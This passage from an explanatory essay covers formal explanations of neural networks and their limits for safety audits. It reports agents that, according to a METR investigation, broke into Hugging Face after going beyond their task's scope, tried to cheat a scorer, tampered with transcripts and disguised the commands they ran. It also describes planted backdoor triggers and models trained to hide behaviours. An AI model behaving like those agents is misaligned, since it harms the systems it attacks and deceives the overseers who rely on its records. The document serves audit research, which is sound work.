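*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls such an explanation a probabilistic sufficient reason. A set of features S qualifies if fixing those features preserves the decision with probability at least 1 − δ under a chosen distribution over inputs, where δ is the failure rate that the user tolerates. This probability is the precision of S, the same quantity that Anchors estimates. With δ = 1%, the set {3} qualifies because the decision persists with probability 767/768, or about 99.9%.

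With δ = 10%, however, even the empty set qualifies. The network returns class 1 for 91% of all inputs, so the decision usually stays the same even when no part of the original input is kept. The same would happen with a language model that behaves safely on 99.9% of prompts. At δ = 1%, the empty set would be a probabilistic reason for every safe decision, and an auditor would learn nothing about any of those decisions from the explanation.

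Relaxing the guarantee doesn't make the smallest explanation easy to find either. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks. PP is a class of problems such as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs have some property, which generally requires a kind of counting. The NP part adds a search through the possible sets of features. With n features, even finding a set whose size is within a factor of slightly less than n of the smallest is NP-hard.

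Checking one proposed set is much easier if an estimate will do. An auditor can keep S fixed, fill in the rest at random N times, and run the model on each result. Let p be the true failure rate, which is the probability that a random completion changes the decision. The probability of seeing no change in N independent completions is

> (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN) for small p.

At p = 3/N this is e^(−3), or about 5%. So if the auditor sees no change, 3/N is an approximate upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Three thousand completions without a change give a limit of 0.1%, and three million give a limit of one in a million. At 10,000 prompts a second, the cluster imagined earlier would need five minutes for the larger sample. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or internals, so this method works for frontier models today.

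The limit is valid only if the auditor chose S before drawing the sample. An auditor who tries a thousand sets, each with a true failure rate of exactly 3/N, should expect about fifty of them to pass by luck. Testing the chosen set again on fresh completions fixes this.

A more serious limitation is that the result applies only to the distribution that produced the completions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an instruction to ask for permission is enough to stop an assistant from deleting files unasked. The auditor keeps the instruction, varies the rest of the prompt three million times, and sees no unwanted deletion. Now suppose a particular three-token phrase triggers deletion whenever it appears at a certain position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, only one in 10¹⁵ random completions would contain the phrase there. The sample would almost certainly miss the trigger, even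 though the limit of one in a million on the rate of unwanted deletions would be correct.

An attacker who knows the trigger phrase doesn't choose prompts at random and will succeed every time. Attackers who don't know it can still search for prompts that work, which also makes failures far more common than in the auditor's sample. A sufficient reason would rule out the trigger if the allowed inputs include it.

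Rare failures can also matter without an attacker. A failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures in a billion prompts even if users' prompts followed the distribution the auditor sampled from, which in practice they won't. Bassan and colleagues add that mixing parts of one input with random values often produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model's behaviour on these can make a set look more or less sufficient than it is.

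### Ranges and formulas instead of fixed values

Another approach keeps the guarantee exact but makes each explanation cover more inputs. An inflated explanation (Izza et al., 2024, *Delivering Inflated Explanations*) gives each feature a range instead of a single value. In the toy network, the sufficient reason {1, 3} guarantees class 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The guarantee still holds if x₁ is anywhere from 1 to 4 and x₃ anywhere from 2 to 4, because 6x₁ + 5x₃ is then at least 16 and 4x₂ is at most 16.

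Someone who widened x₁ first could let it go down to 1/6, but would then have to keep x₃ at 3 or above. The order affects the result, as it does in the deletion algorithm. Inflation doesn't reduce the number of features, but it can make them more informative. For text, the counterpart of a range would be a set of alternative tokens. An auditor might learn that any of fifty client names guarantees the same decision, which suggests that the model isn't singling out the one in the prompt.

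Kolárik and colleagues object that such ranges restrict each feature separately and can't express relations between features. Their explanations can be any logical formula that guarantees the decision. To find one, they use a solver to prove that three statements contradict one another: a description of the network, the values of the input, and the claim that the network returns a different class. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a condition that is usually weaker than the exact input values but still guarantees the class. This needs only one proof, instead of one query per feature.

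To make the proof easier, one version of the method holds every ReLU unit in the state it has for the input being explained, either on or off, and adds these states to the explanation as conditions. At the input (1, 1, 3), one hidden unit of the toy network is on and the other is off. As long as neither switches, the network returns class 1, so the explanation can be:

> 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃.

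This covers the input (0, 2, 2), which the ranges above exclude, but it excludes (1, 4, 2), which they cover. Holding the units fixed makes the proof faster but leaves out some inputs.

Kolárik and colleagues tested fully connected networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units each. The older method they build on never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. In checks on small networks that predict heart attack risk, fixing the units usually made the explanations more general, perhaps because the solver had simpler conditions to generalise from.

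The drawback is length. An explanation from VeriX takes up a few kilobytes, while theirs can take up tens or even hundreds of megabytes. A hundred megabytes of plain text would fill about 50,000 pages. This is partly because the version that fixes every unit needs 700 conditions for fourteen layers of 50 units, and each condition can involve all 784 pixels of a digit.

Kolárik and colleagues argue that the formulas are still interpretable because other programs can turn them into pictures. One program takes a few seconds to find an image that differs from the original but still satisfies the formula, which shows how far certain pixels can be darkened without changing the class. Each picture shows only one of the inputs the formula covers, so an auditor who looks only at pictures can miss a surprising condition elsewhere in the formula. These explanations seem better suited to software, which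 could, for instance, check whether a new input falls under an existing guarantee.

### Networks that explain themselves

Instead of searching for an explanation after training, Bassan and colleagues train the network to produce a short one along with each decision. Besides its usual output, the network gives every feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation S. During training, the network processes each input a second time with S unchanged and the other features replaced. The training objective adds up three penalties:

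> total loss = prediction error + λ × (loss for a changed decision) + ξ × (size of the explanation)

The weights λ and ξ set how much each penalty counts. A large ξ gives shorter explanations, but these fail more often.

For images, Bassan and colleagues mostly replace the other features using an adversarial attack with changes of up to ε = 0.12, but they also try random values. For text, they use either random words or a placeholder token that stands for a missing word. The placeholder gives the weakest guarantee, because it tests only one alternative input. The table shows the results for images and two language tasks: judging film reviews and deciding how the meanings of two sentences are related.

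| Task | Replacement for the other features | Share of input in the explanation | Decision stayed the same | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| MNIST | random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | attack | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | attack | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | placeholder | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
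| Film reviews | random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| Sentence pairs | placeholder | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| Sentence pairs | random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The image explanations are very short. For MNIST, they cover 1.4% of the image, or 11 pixels, while VeriX+ needed at least 101 on average, even for smaller changes. But VeriX+ explained different networks and proved its explanations sufficient, whereas an attack can only fail to find a counterexample. Explanations from Anchors withstood the same attack on 97.5% of MNIST images, but in the MNIST tests described earlier, a verifier confirmed only 25% of Anchors' explanations. These results don't contradict each other, since the networks and settings differ here too, but the gap is a reason not to treat a failed attack as a proof. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against almost one explanation in five.

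For text, the explanations contain between 29% and 54% of the input, so an auditor would save little reading. The two sizes near 50% are suspicious. In a separate test on MNIST, Bassan and colleagues found that explanations settle at half of the input when the penalty for size is very weak. They attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, which selects about half of the features arbitrarily at the start of training. The same may have happened with random words. If so, many of the words in those explanations are there by accident.

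These networks produce explanations almost instantly, and a verifier could then check a proposed set with a single query, instead of the hundreds needed to find one from scratch. But the method requires training the model for this purpose, with an extra pass for every input, which Bassan and colleagues say at least doubles the computation. It can't explain a model already trained in the ordinary way.

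### Explanation size as a warning signal

The size of an explanation can be useful even if nobody reads the explanation. On the fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations of correct decisions averaged 177 pixels, and explanations of wrong ones averaged 399. This makes sense if the network tends to be wrong about inputs near the boundary between two classes. Small changes can easily alter such a decision, so more of the input has to stay fixed.

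One test of whether explanation size could help expose mistakes used 500 correct and 500 wrong decisions from each of two datasets, MNIST and traffic signs. For each dataset, a simple classifier was trained on 700 of these decisions, using explanation size and the network's confidence, and tested on the other 300. It told right from wrong in 82% of cases for MNIST and 73% for traffic signs, where guessing would give about 50%. Size alone was about as informative as confidence alone.

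In practice, mistakes are much rarer than in this test. The MNIST network is wrong about 6% of the time. If the detector caught 82% of the network's mistakes and flagged 18% of its correct decisions, more than three out of four warnings would be false alarms.

Explanation size did better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues gave the convolutional MNIST network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all greyscale and the same size. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit. Explanation size scored 93% for photographs and 98% for traffic signs, where chance is 50%, and did better than the network's confidence in both cases.

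Photographs and road signs look nothing like handwritten digits, so this was an easy test. Explanation size also takes far longer to compute than confidence, which the network outputs with every decision. VeriX+ took an average of 42 seconds to explain a single digit on this network. Since explanation size seems to reflect how close an input is to a decision boundary, a faster estimate of that distance might work as well.

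A short explanation could mislead a safety audit. If a model has learned to respond to a trigger phrase regardless of the rest of the prompt, the phrase alone may be a sufficient reason. The explanation would then be very short, and a detector that treats long explanations as the warning sign would rate the decision among the safest.

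## Which safety questions can an explanation in terms of inputs answer?

A trigger phrase can be a sufficient reason by itself, but only for inputs that contain it. An invented program that reviews code shows what an auditor can learn from other inputs. It reads files of five tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, and flags or approves each file. The token F is a security flaw if it stands at position 1. The other positions hold comments, which shouldn't affect the decision. But someone has planted a trigger, the token T:

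> The reviewer flags a file if position 1 holds F and no position holds T. It approves all other files.

### Networks that compute the same function

Engineers could build this reviewer in different ways. In one version, the overriding network, a unit that detects F becomes active even when the file contains T, but a later layer discards the unit's signal. In another, the blinded network, T keeps the unit from becoming active. Both networks make the same decision on every file.

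They therefore have the same sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for every decision, since both definitions depend only on f. The same is true of models that return a number, under Marques-Silva's definition mentioned earlier.

Darwiche and Hirth use this. They convert a classifier into a logical circuit that makes the same decisions, and then explain the circuit. From it they compute the "complete reason" for a decision, a formula that joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For the alarm's first night, this is "(a and b) or c". Different circuits for the same classifier can produce formulas that look different, but the same inputs satisfy all of them. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) adds that anyone who has the complete reason can work out the sufficient reasons without going back to the classifier. That is convenient for computation,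 but it also means that even a full list of reasons contains no information about how the classifier was built.

This information matters when someone tries to repair the code reviewer. Removing the layer that discards the signal would fix the overriding network but do nothing for the blinded network, which has no such layer. An auditor could tell the two networks apart by recording their activations, but not from any explanation in terms of tokens.

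### Is behaviour all that matters?

Auditors wouldn't need to tell the two networks apart if they had a guarantee for every file the reviewer would ever receive, and if nobody ever retrained it. The reviewer does harm only by approving flawed files, and both networks approve the same ones. Such a guarantee would even be better than an account of the mechanism, which might be mistaken.

A guarantee covers a stated set of allowed inputs, but in practice the model will receive others. Suppose the company later lets the reviewer read six-token files. One version of the reviewer looks for T at every position of a file, while another looks only at the first five. On five-token files, they compute the same function and have the same sufficient reasons. But if a six-token file has F at the beginning and T at the end, the first version approves it and the second flags it. Nobody could have predicted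 this difference from explanations of five-token files alone, but someone who understood how each version searches for T could have.

So even an auditor who cares only about behaviour can use mechanisms as evidence about inputs outside the allowed set. Mechanisms can also be evidence about the model after retraining, which replaces f with a new function to which the old proofs don't apply. The objection is still right that a claim about mechanism helps a safety audit only if it improves predictions of what the model will do.

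### Looking for the trigger

Now suppose the auditor doesn't know about T and computes sufficient reasons for individual files. In the table, a dash stands for an ordinary comment or a harmless piece of code, and any token can appear at any position.

| File | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Do the reasons include T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F – – T – | approve | {4} | yes |
| F – – – – | flag | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | no |
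| – – – – – | approve | {1} | no |
| – – – T – | approve | {1} and {4} | only if the auditor gets {4} |

The explanation of the file "F – – T –" is that T at position 4 guarantees approval whatever the other four positions hold, even a flaw. The proof covers 10²⁰ files, and anyone who reads it will see that something is wrong. An auditor could not wish for a better explanation, but getting it required a file that already contained the trigger.

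For the flawed file without T, the only sufficient reason is the whole file. Position 1 must be included because another token there would remove the flaw, and every other position must be included because it could otherwise hold T. For a reviewer without a trigger, the reason would be {1}, so an auditor who knows that comments shouldn't matter has grounds for suspicion. However, the explanation doesn't identify T. Whole-text explanations also occur when a network is merely fragile, which may be why La Malfa and colleagues couldn't find a shorter explanation for one film review.

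When the verifier tests whether position 2 can be left free, exactly one of the 99,999 possible replacements changes the decision, so the verifier's counterexample must be "F T – – –". An auditor who keeps the counterexamples will therefore find the trigger, which the finished explanation doesn't reveal. Finding a one-token trigger doesn't require a verifier, though, because the exhaustive check of single-token changes described earlier would find it.

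A longer trigger is harder to find and also makes the explanation look less suspicious. Suppose the reviewer approves a flawed file only if it contains three particular tokens in a row. In the file "F – – – –", this trigger could occupy positions 2 to 4 or 3 to 5 without replacing the flaw. A sufficient reason can rule it out by fixing just one position in each of these stretches. The sufficient reasons are therefore {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 2, 5}, and {1, 3} contains only the flaw and one ordinary comment token. Testing every single-token change would not expose the trigger either, because changing any one comment token leaves the decision the same.

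The deletion algorithm can still reach the trigger phrase. If it frees positions 2 and 3 and then tests position 4, the only counterexample is the file with the complete phrase at those positions. That file is one of 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to try one by one, so a verifier would have to find it by analysing the network. In a long prompt with hundreds of free positions, the counterexample would also contain many arbitrary tokens unrelated to the trigger. The auditor could filter these out by computing a sufficient reason for the counterexample itself. If the file still contains the flaw, that reason consists of the phrase alone.

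For a file without a flaw, the harmless token at position 1 guarantees approval and is the only sufficient reason. This explanation is correct, but it would be the same for a reviewer without a trigger, so it doesn't help the auditor find out whether the reviewer has one. Most files that a reviewer sees probably have no flaw.

Restricting the allowed inputs can hide the trigger. Suppose each token may be replaced only with its 15 nearest neighbours in meaning. Someone who plants a trigger has good reason to choose a rare token, which is unlikely to be a neighbour of any token in an ordinary comment. If T is not an allowed replacement, the verifier never checks an input that contains it, so the sufficient reason for "F – – – –" is {1}, which looks healthy.

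### Does the decision depend on something it shouldn't?

The comments in the code reviewer example are what fairness research calls protected features, which should play no part in the decision. The usual examples are gender and ethnicity. The test for bias in film reviews described earlier builds on Darwiche and Hirth's theorem that changing only protected features can alter a decision exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one of them.

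If some sufficient reason for a decision contains no protected feature, changing only protected features doesn't affect that reason, so the decision can't change. Conversely, if changing only protected features can't alter the decision, the unprotected features together are sufficient, and some subset of them is a sufficient reason.

Their example is a college that admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected. The four applicants in the table all have good grades.

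| Applicant | Passed exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | no | yes | yes | admit | {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown} |
| Lisa | yes | no | yes | admit | {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown} |
| Heather | no | no | yes | admit | {grades, hometown} |
| Nancy | no | no | no | reject | {exam, gender, hometown} |

The decision to admit Bob is biased, although neither his gender nor his hometown is necessary for it. He would still be admitted if he were a woman or came from a poor town, but he would be rejected if both were true. An auditor who tested one protected feature at a time would therefore wrongly clear the decision. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* states the correct test in terms of contrastive explanations. A decision is biased exactly when at least one of them consists only of protected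 features, as {gender, hometown} does for Bob.

The regions that La Malfa and colleagues use for text also contain vectors that don't correspond to any word, so a finding of bias like the one on the *Frida* review could depend on a "name" that doesn't exist.

For a large language model, an auditor can avoid this problem by testing actual words. When the coding assistant wrote a program with a security hole, the client's name was the suspected cause. The auditor can replace that name throughout the prompt with each of 10,000 other names and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. On the cluster imagined earlier, which runs 10,000 prompts a second, this takes one second if the decision is a single token, and less than ten minutes if it is a 500-token reply that a scanner then checks for holes. With the random numbers fixed, the result is exact for that prompt and that list of names, and the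 method works on models of any size.

If the hole disappears for some of the names, the decision depends on the name. If it never disappears, the name may still matter, because the prompt might also contain the title of a project for the same client, and either could be enough to produce the hole. Replacing both together would reveal this, but only an auditor who had thought of the project title would try it.

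### From one decision to all of them

Lisa's case shows how a single explanation can support a claim about the whole classifier. The decision about her is unbiased because one sufficient reason for it, {grades, exam}, contains no protected feature. But her other sufficient reason, {grades, hometown}, includes the protected feature hometown, which proves that the classifier makes biased decisions about other people.

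Since the hometown can't be dropped from this reason, good grades alone don't guarantee admission, and the college rejects at least one applicant with good grades. If that applicant's hometown were rich, she would have both features of the reason and the college would admit her. So two applicants can differ only in their hometown and get different decisions, as Nancy and Heather do. Darwiche and Hirth prove in general that a classifier is biased exactly when a protected feature occurs in a sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions.

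This helps an auditor only if the program returns a reason that reveals the bias. If it returned {grades, exam} for Lisa, the bias would stay hidden. In a similar example from *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), an applicant named Robin has five sufficient reasons for admission, three of which include her hometown. An auditor who received one of the five at random would have a 40% chance of missing the evidence.

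One explanation can prove that a fault exists, but proving that there are none is much harder, because each explanation covers only the inputs that share its fixed features. For the code reviewer with the single-token trigger, the number of explanations needed depends heavily on whether it approves or flags the files. A harmless token at position 1 is a sufficient reason that covers 10²⁰ files, so about 100,000 explanations are enough to cover every file it approves. The files it flags, about 10²⁰ of them, have to be explained one at a time, because each one's only sufficient reason is the entire file. At one explanation per second, that would take about three trillion years.

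Guarantees over nearby inputs still leave too many inputs to cover. If each of the five tokens may be replaced with 15 others, a proof covers at most 16⁵ files, or about a million. There are 10²⁵ possible files, so covering them all would take at least about 10¹⁹ proofs. An auditor may learn a lot about a thousand transcripts from their explanations, but the proofs don't combine into a claim about prompts they don't cover.

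An auditor can give the verifier the general claim directly. To prove that the reviewer flags every flawed file, the auditor would take all files with F at position 1 as the allowed inputs and ask whether the empty set is sufficient for flagging. This is a single query with four free positions, and the verifier would return a counterexample containing T. Proving that a language model never writes insecure code requires the same kind of query with every position of the prompt free, which is infeasible for the reasons given earlier.

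*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) gives another global method for small classifiers, which uses logic to derive one description that covers every biased decision. For the college, the description would be "good grades and a failed exam", since gender and hometown affect the decision only for those applicants. The efficient version of the method needs both the classifier and its opposite as formulas of a particular kind, which is unrealistic for a large neural network.

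### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real investigation shows which of an auditor's questions concern inputs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reconstructed what the agents did and why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

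The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent attacks a program through a particular vulnerability to retrieve a secret piece of data. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages through a shared software repository. They looked for ways to cheat the program that scored their work, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

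METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The right-hand column gives what a sufficient reason could contribute if computing one were possible.

| METR's question | Possible contribution of a sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and how did OpenAI use them? | none |
| What prompts and instructions did the agents receive? | which parts of them settled an action |
| What were the key actions, in order? | none |
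| What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change? | a test of the reasons the agents gave |
| Did the agents try to conceal their actions? | what in the input settled an attempt to conceal |
| Did the agents collaborate, and how? | whether another agent's message settled an action |
| Did the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour? | whether the impossible task settled an action |

Investigators can answer most of these questions from records, as they did here. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. A sufficient reason would be most useful where the records don't show which of several circumstances mattered.

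The fourth question is of this kind. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond the scope of its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Either circumstance might have been enough, or the agent might have needed both. An auditor could replace the impossible task with a solvable one, the peers' messages with neutral ones, or both, then run the agent on the original input and these three variants. If it attacked whenever the task was impossible, whatever its peers wrote, then the impossible task was sufficient over these four inputs, and the explanation did not need to mention the peers.

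Such a test would also have to remove the agent's own earlier text. A written decision to continue could by itself be a sufficient reason for the next command, as with the agent that had announced it would delete a log file.

METR's account of motives depends on what the agents wrote. AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled their apparent reasons, often several for each agent. The labels included an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89, and an interest in helping other agents for 21. METR warns that it didn't have time to inspect these labels in detail. Changing the agents' inputs would provide a different kind of evidence. If agents attacked just as readily without any mention of the scorer in their inputs, the scorer would not have settled their decision, however often they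 wrote about it.

A similar approach could help with the question about concealment. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts. An auditor could edit an agent's copy of the paper to say that the scorer doesn't read them. If the tampering then stopped, it depended on the mistaken belief. An auditor would be more worried if it continued.

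A proof about concealment must also define the decision correctly. Some agents found a way to show a harmless command in the transcript while running a different one. METR found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small tests. A sufficient reason for the tokens of the visible command could therefore be correct without explaining the command that ran.

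None of these experiments was possible at the time. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so METR couldn't evaluate f on changed inputs. Most transcripts were also extremely long, often many millions of tokens, and the majority lacked small parts of the agent's activity. It might therefore have been impossible to recover the exact input behind a given command.

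METR also lists topics that the investigation left out. One is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Explanations of the recorded actions can't rule this out, because some other allowed input might lead to a worse action. Another is whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and answering that requires a survey of many incidents.

An audit may also ask how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A sufficient reason doesn't address this, because it takes the trained model as given. One could instead define a function from the training data to the agent's action, but each evaluation would require training the model again.

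A sufficient reason for the attack also wouldn't establish what the agents ultimately wanted. An agent that only wants to pass its test and one that wants access to as many systems as possible might issue the same command on the same input, with the same sufficient reason. The labels contain both motives, since 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in infrastructure or passwords. An auditor would need an input on which the two motives lead to different actions, such as one that already includes the scorer's complete source code. An agent that only wanted to understand the scorer would then have no further reason to attack Hugging Face.

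## What do audits of internal mechanisms find, and how far can they be trusted?

An auditor who can't find an input on which two motives would lead to different behavior can look for the difference inside the model. This requires the network's weights, and the methods are much less exact than a proof. But they work on models with tens of billions of parameters, far larger than any a verifier can explain.

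### From activations to a hypothesis

The overriding version of the code reviewer approves the file "F – – T –" even though F is a security flaw. Suppose an auditor has this network but doesn't know about T. The auditor can easily record the activations, but interpreting them is harder because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Auditors therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions, called sparse features, from a large dictionary. People or other language models then work out what a feature stands for from the texts on which it is most active. In the reviewer, one feature might be active on files with the flaw and another on files with T.

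The auditor then estimates how much each feature contributes to the output, either directly or through later features. The strongest contributions form a claimed circuit. In this example, the circuit would show the flaw feature pushing the output towards "flag" and the T feature cancelling that effect.

These estimates can be wrong, so the auditor next tests them on the network itself by switching off the T feature and running the remaining layers. If the reviewer now flags the file, the approval depended on that feature. Auditors can also add a direction to the activations, a method called steering, and see how the output changes. Finally, the auditor turns the result into a hypothesis about behaviour, such as "the reviewer approves any file that contains T", and tests it on new files.

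Some tools help auditors form a hypothesis faster, but auditors still have to test it. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens, skipping the remaining layers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced a variant, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), it corrects for changes in representation between layers, which makes early layers easier to read. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language.

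### The auditing game

Nobody can say how often such audits succeed on ordinary models, because nobody knows what hidden faults those models have. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether auditors find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed turning this into a game in which one team trains a model with a known fault and other teams try to discover it. Their model had learned to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores replies during training. This aim is close to that of the assistant in the first section, which seeks high marks whether or not its replies are right. The trainers also taught the model to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Sparse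 features were one of several techniques available, and Szablewski and colleagues say that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

Four teams are a small sample, and they can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from later in 2025, replaces the human teams with AI agents. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools. In one published run, internal evidence led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a test then confirmed it.

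A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Much of that gain could come from making more attempts, since four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time.

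Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. That is good evidence that internal tools can help, but it comes from one model, and Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents. An outside auditor would rarely have the training data.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviours include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. There are four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from transcripts that demonstrate it, and two from invented documents that describe it. In each pair, one model had ordinary further training on replies that don't reveal the behaviour. The other had training that also penalised confessions,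 using a method called KTO, which made it better at hiding the behaviour.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model decided that any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times for every model and tool. The table gives success rates for the chat-only agent and some of the twelve tools.

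| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none, only chat | 35.5% |
| the target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| the target writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| the target continues a reply that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| any of these three, with prompts from the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
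| transcripts from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, were sparse features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On the easiest group of models, those trained on documents with only ordinary concealment training, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points or slightly more on both groups with KTO training.

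Extra information can harm an audit. A model steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents overlooked good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the active sparse features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The agents saw it but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

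Sparse features helped a great deal with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. On the easiest kind of target, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse features. But it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

The white-box tools didn't help with a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. They read the model's activations on generic prompts, and a prompt that doesn't mention Anthropic probably leaves this behaviour inactive. Similarly, a sufficient reason for a file without T doesn't reveal the code reviewer's trigger. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did work. It invented users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them.

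An audit also needs a false-positive rate, which is how often the agent would report a problem in a healthy model. The benchmark doesn't show this, because all 56 models had something to find and the agent had ten guesses.

### Rules with a known answer

AuditBench leaves it unclear how much of what an agent learns with a white-box tool comes from inside the model, and how much it could have learned by questioning the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate the two. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no according to a planted decision tree. The input has ten named fields, and the tree uses one to four of them.

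This is close to the setting of sufficient reasons. In one scenario, the model must answer whether to violate a safety policy. An example rule gives "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Under that rule, those three conditions guarantee a "yes" whatever the other seven fields contain. The guarantee may not hold for the trained models, which followed their rules on more than 95% of validation inputs.

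A third of the models learned to state their true rule when asked, another third learned to state a false one, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. An agent saw one model's decisions on ten random inputs, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict that model's decisions on other inputs. The table gives the percentage of these predictions that were correct.

| Besides the ten decisions | No explanation | False explanation | True explanation |
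|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| gradients | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| sparse features | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| nothing, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 78.5 | 76.3 |

When the model's answers about itself were truthful, questioning it worked best. Otherwise, only the two gradient methods helped. A gradient measures how much a tiny change to each input field would shift the model's preference between yes and no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Both methods use the model's weights, but they produce a ranking of input fields. So the most useful white-box signal in this benchmark reveals very little about mechanism. It gives a rough estimate of which parts of the input settle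 the decision, which a sufficient reason identifies exactly.

The last row of the table is another reason for caution. It gives the results for a program that used the fact that the rule was a decision tree but did not examine the model's internals. This program did better than plain gradients both when the explanations were false and when they were true, and it almost matched relevance patching when they were false.

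The gradient methods look better on a narrower task. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the agent identified the fields in the rule, regardless of the exact thresholds. Without explanations from the model, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Its lead in accuracy was about ten points with only three decisions to learn from, and shrank as the number of decisions grew. Real auditors can usually run far more than ten prompts and can choose which ones. But a real prompt isn't divided into ten named fields, and guidance on where to look is more useful when there are millions of places to check.

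To test whether better use of the tools would change the result, Zhong and colleagues gave a coding agent about 25 hours to improve the auditing agent. It tried 78 variants, including many based on sparse features and attention weights. The best gained one or two points of accuracy over relevance patching, and none found a new source of information.

### How much depends on the test model?

All these results come from deliberately damaged models, and how they were damaged might determine what the tools find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that the networks researchers share as test cases represent a broad range of systems, and warns that working only on these test cases can produce true statements of little practical use.

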